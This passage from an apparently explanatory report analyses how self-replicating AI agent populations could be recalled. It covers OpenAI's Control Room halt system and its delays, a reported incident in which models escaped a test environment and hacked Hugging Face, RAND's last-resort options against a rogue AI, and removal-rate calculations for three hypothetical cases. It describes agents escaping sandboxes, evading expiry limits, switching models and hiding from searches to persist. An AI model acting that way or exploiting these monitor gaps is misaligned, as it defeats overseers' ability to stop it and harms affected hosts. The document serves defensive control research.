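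The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have measured the rate for real agents. It would be zero if agents copied themselves exactly, and might reach 100% if they tried to remove the limit. The calculation is most useful for accidental losses, such as when an agent rewrites its instructions and leaves out a line.

### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has built something close to expiry by default for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs using the company's models across its research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause them.

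According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends the identity of a suspect job to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns.

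The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job, and that decision may take much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring after the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives no times for detecting the incident, containing it or attributing it to OpenAI's models. In it, OpenAI promises a technical report and sets targets for future cases.

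OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system identifies concerning activity. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. These two steps could take about an hour in total. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent working at that speed could make one or two copies before the pause. The delay may now be shorter in some cases, because 凤凰网 reports that monitoring models can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough.

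OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. A company that released cheap agents in large numbers might be unwilling to pay for that.

The halt system is one of several safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. OpenAI also trains its models without an internet connection. It stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Keeping models offline matters for a recall because Control Room works only inside OpenAI's own research systems, and public services have separate shutdown procedures. Control Room could not stop a copy of a model on somebody else's computer, or an open-weight model that an OpenAI model had installed elsewhere.

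### Global measures as a last resort

If agents spread too widely for hosts and suppliers to stop them, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses three. It covers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, and only the extreme case in which an AI that can survive without human maintainers is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

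The most destructive option would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Vermeer doubts this would be viable.

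Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hard to do. A government could try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But many networks keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A government could also try to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. A third method is to cut physical connections. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, although private links and satellites would remain.

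Vermeer concludes that an internet shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. People would still have to remove the AI from every infected computer and coordinate that work without the internet. Agents that depend on a company's model would stop during the shutdown, but the company could stop them with far less disruption by refusing their requests.

The third measure is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer considers digital vermin, which would spread and use up the rogue AI's computing power, and programs that would find and delete the rogue AI. Digital vermin would be a self-sustaining release, so Vermeer would ideally give them an off switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it against them.

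Programs that hunt and delete the rogue AI might have access to entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But restrictions that keep these programs under human control could also make them less effective. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls such tools highly speculative.

These are reasons to doubt a global emergency response, but we can infer little from them about smaller outbreaks. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating part of a network, and expects them to be better when defenders can identify specific targets. Vermeer also recommends agreeing on a coordinated response before a crisis, since a government acting alone and at short notice would probably fail. *Personality Self-Replicators* also urges hosts, model suppliers and financial services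 to plan in advance, while a population might still be small enough to stop before it adapts.

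## Working through three cases

The three populations below are hypothetical, as are any numbers without a source. In the first, agents copy only their text files and all rely on one company's model. In the second, copies of an open-weight model run on poorly secured household devices. In the third, agents need credentials that expire unless their owner renews them.

| | One model supplier | Household devices | Expiring credentials |
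|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop new releases** | Yes, but the copies carry on | No, because anyone can launch more | Yes, if renewals stop too |
| **Disable existing copies** | Nearly all, at their next request | Some, device by device | Yes, within a day |
| **Disable or remove every descendant** | Probably | Very unlikely | Yes, unless some have escaped the limit |
| **Restore the earlier state** | No | No | No |
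| **Fact that would change the verdict** | Copies can use another model | Copying depends on a separate server | Copies can get credentials elsewhere |

### Agents that depend on one supplier

A small company launched a sales agent that rents its own servers and pays for them out of its commissions. There are now 2,000 copies, all using the same supplier's model. Each week one agent in five copies itself and one in ten runs out of money, so the population grows by about 10%. The agents have no built-in limit. The company has stopped launching new ones, but this has made no visible difference.

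The supplier can stop the agents by refusing their requests. It doesn't need to know where the servers are or which copy descended from which. Copies that have rewritten their own instructions stop too, because they still need the model. This would count as a recall if the supplier recognised every copy, even though the files would stay on the servers until the hosts deleted them. If it recognised only 99% of the 2,000 copies, the remaining 20 would take about 48 weeks to grow back to that number, so the supplier would have time to look for them.

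Restoring the earlier state is much harder. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may already have delegated work to another agent, scheduled an action for later or started a program that runs independently. A scheduled bank payment doesn't need a model, so it would still go through after the cut-off. The cut-off also wouldn't reverse changes the agents had made to other organisations' systems.

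The verdict depends on the agents having no other model to switch to. An assessor could test this by running some of the copies on a closed network, refusing their requests and making another model available. If none of 100 copies switched, the true share could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 60 of the 2,000, enough to rebuild the population.

### An open-weight model on household devices

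In this case, 10,000 copies run on television boxes and routers without their owners' knowledge. The population doubles every three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that doubling might take days. No supplier can cut the copies off and they have no expiry date, so the thousands of device owners and their internet providers would have to remove them.

Removal has to outpace copying. A population that doubles every d days multiplies by 2^(1/d) each day. If defenders remove a share r of the copies each day, the population shrinks only if

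2^(1/d) × (1 − r) < 1, which means r > 1 − 2^(−1/d).

The minimum is about 21% a day for a three-day doubling time and 9% for a seven-day one.

Suppose defenders remove 30% of the copies each day. The population then changes by a factor of 1.26 × 0.7, or about 0.88, each day, and 10,000 copies take about 73 days to fall to one. Going from 100 copies to one takes half of that time. If the defenders stop when 100 copies are left, the population returns to 10,000 in about 20 days.

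A single copy could have started the population, but the defenders would have to remove about 32,000 in all, because the population keeps multiplying during the clean-up. The imbalance is greater than with *Wolbachia*, where removing it can take 15 times as many mosquitoes as establishing it.

A clean-up of household devices suggests that 30% a day is optimistic. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a 2019 study, followed 220 customers of an internet provider whose devices had caught Mirai, a program that takes over poorly secured devices. When the provider notified customers and quarantined their connections, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, equivalent to a steady rate of about 16.5% a day. That rate would shrink a population that would otherwise double every seven days, although 10,000 copies would take about 113 days to fall to one. A population that would otherwise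 double every three days would still grow, doubling about every two weeks.

Emails alone had no observable effect in the study, but 58–74% of infections cleared up among customers who received no notice. An AI replicator might not disappear so readily, because restarting a device usually removes Mirai but would not remove a model saved in the device's storage. The study also covered only detected infections.

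The removal formula assumes that defenders can find every copy. Suppose instead that 1% of devices are out of reach, perhaps because their internet providers won't cooperate, and that defenders still remove 30% of the copies on other devices each day. The outcome depends on where the copies on the unreachable devices make new ones.

| | Copies on day 20 | Copies on day 73 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can reach every device** | About 800 | 1 |
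| **1% out of reach, new copies land on devices at random** | About 1,500 | About 1,100 |
| **1% out of reach, and so are all copies made there** | About 11,000 | As many as the devices can hold |

In the middle row, the population falls to about 970 by day 41 and then grows by about 0.6% a day, because the hidden copies keep sending new ones to devices that defenders have already cleared. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a more general version of this result. Even if each unauthorised copy leaves fewer than one successor on average, the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit when an expanding population keeps producing more of them.

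Removing the reachable copies faster would not solve this, because the hidden copies would still increase by about 0.26% a day even if defenders cleared all the reachable ones every day. But ordinary losses might be enough to shrink the population. At 30% removal of the reachable copies, it would shrink if owners unplugged or replaced more than about 0.65% of the hidden devices each day. The bottom row is worse because it assumes that hidden copies produce only hidden copies, which could happen if something in their files helped them evade searches.

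The formula also leaves out reinfection. A cleared device that still has the same security flaw can catch the replicator again, and each reinfection cancels a removal. In the Mirai study, only 5% of the customers who had cleared an infection were reinfected in the next five months, which was surprisingly low given the team's laboratory tests. An agent that looked for new ways into a device might reinfect more often than Mirai did.

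A limited supply of devices would help the defenders. At its initial growth rate, the population would reach the earlier estimate of 133,000 copies on two million devices in about 11 days. Growth would have to slow before then, and the defenders could stop it with a lower removal rate. But clearing a device makes room for another copy unless the owner also fixes the flaw. Splitting each model across 15 devices would also help the defenders, because losing one device would stop the whole copy until it found a replacement.

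Agents might also respond to the clean-up, for example by staying inactive during searches. The removal rate would then fall over time, and once it dropped below 21% a day, the population would start growing again.

Recall would look much more feasible if the copies needed a separate server to direct further copying, as in the replication test by Zhou and Freeman. Defenders could stop all further copying by seizing that server. Clearing 16.5% of the remaining copies a day would then reduce 10,000 copies to one in about 51 days, and a hidden 1% would stay at 100 copies instead of replacing the ones that were cleared.

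### Agents whose credentials expire

A company runs 5,000 agents with credentials that last 24 hours. The agents can copy themselves, and each copy gets its parent's credential with the same expiry time. To recall them, the company stops renewing credentials. Every agent that still needs one then stops within a day, and nobody has to find it. The agents' files remain, but they are useless without a new credential.

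Of the three cases, this one is closest to RIDL, and it has the same weakness in that a few copies may escape the limit. In the earlier calculation, a failure rate of one in 1,000 per copy left an average of about 21 agents without an expiry date after seven generations. Someone would have to find those agents one by one, as in the household case.

An average loss rate can hide agents that have escaped credential expiry. Crawley and Tanaka treat expiring credentials as a constant loss, in which the same fraction of the remaining agents disappears in each interval. If agents lasted a day on average under that assumption, 37% would still be running after one day, and it would take more than eight days for 5,000 to fall to one. A fixed deadline stops the agents that obey it much faster but has no effect on those that have escaped, so an assessor needs to count the escapees separately.

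Stopping new releases matters more here than in the other two cases, because the company's own agents may be the main source of escapees. Suppose ten agents escape each week and the security team's weekly clean-up halves the number at large. The number just before each clean-up would settle at 20, or at 40 if the company doubled its fleet. Once the company ended the release, the 20 would fall below one in about five weeks, provided the escaped agents didn't multiply faster than the team removed them.

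Expiry would not restore the earlier state either. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. For instance, another program might start a replacement whenever an agent stopped responding, and expiry might make thousands of agents stop responding on the same day.

The verdict would change if copies could get credentials elsewhere or run without any. It would also change if the renewal service approved every request, since the limit would then stop only agents that didn't request renewal.

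### What to measure before a release

An assessor should ask for these results from a closed network before anyone releases the agents:

1. How many working successors each copy leaves, and how quickly, at several population sizes. Crawley and Tanaka recommend deploying gradually larger populations in controlled environments and repeating the tests for each new generation of models.
2. How often copies lose a built-in limit, and whether their own copies lose it too. If none of 3,000 copies escapes, the assessor can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 326,000, the rate that kept the earlier seven-generation example safe, would take nearly a million copies.
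3. What agents do when they lose their model supplier, host or source of money. The tests should remove these one at a time, all together and in the order that defenders would use. Cadotte gives an example in which either of two sets of rules would eliminate a population, but switching back and forth between them makes it double every generation.
4. How long a full rehearsal of the recall takes, from the decision to stop until the last agent, delegated task and scheduled action has ended. The agents must not be able to edit the records of the rehearsal.
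5. What share of copies a search finds. One way to measure this is to hide 200 inactive copies on the network and have a separate team look for them. If the team finds 190, a real search would probably miss at least 5%, since agents might also hide themselves.

### What to measure after a release ends

Some evidence is available only after the last launch, as it was with *Wolbachia*. An assessor should then ask for:

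1. The number of copies that started after the last launch. Older copies may keep running for months in a population that is dying out, so new ones are better evidence of whether it sustains itself. Egg traps serve the same purpose for mosquitoes.
2. Separate counts of copies that defenders have removed, copies that are still running and copies whose state is unknown. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that checks home devices for malware and told 171 users that they had an infection. At least a day later, 67 of them checked again, and 59 were clean. The other 104 either never checked again or did so too early for a reliable result. The true clean-up rate could therefore have been anywhere from 35% to 95%.
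3. The files of any survivors, to check for a shared change that helped them escape.
4. Repeated searches over a period that matches the doubling time. If a search can detect a population only once it reaches about 1,000 copies, a single missed copy that doubles every three days could stay hidden for 30 days. With a seven-day doubling time, it could stay hidden for 70. No waiting period rules out a stored backup that somebody starts later.
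5. A record of what the agents changed elsewhere, including payments, passwords they learned and work they passed to other systems. Someone has to check and repair each of these separately, even if every agent has stopped.
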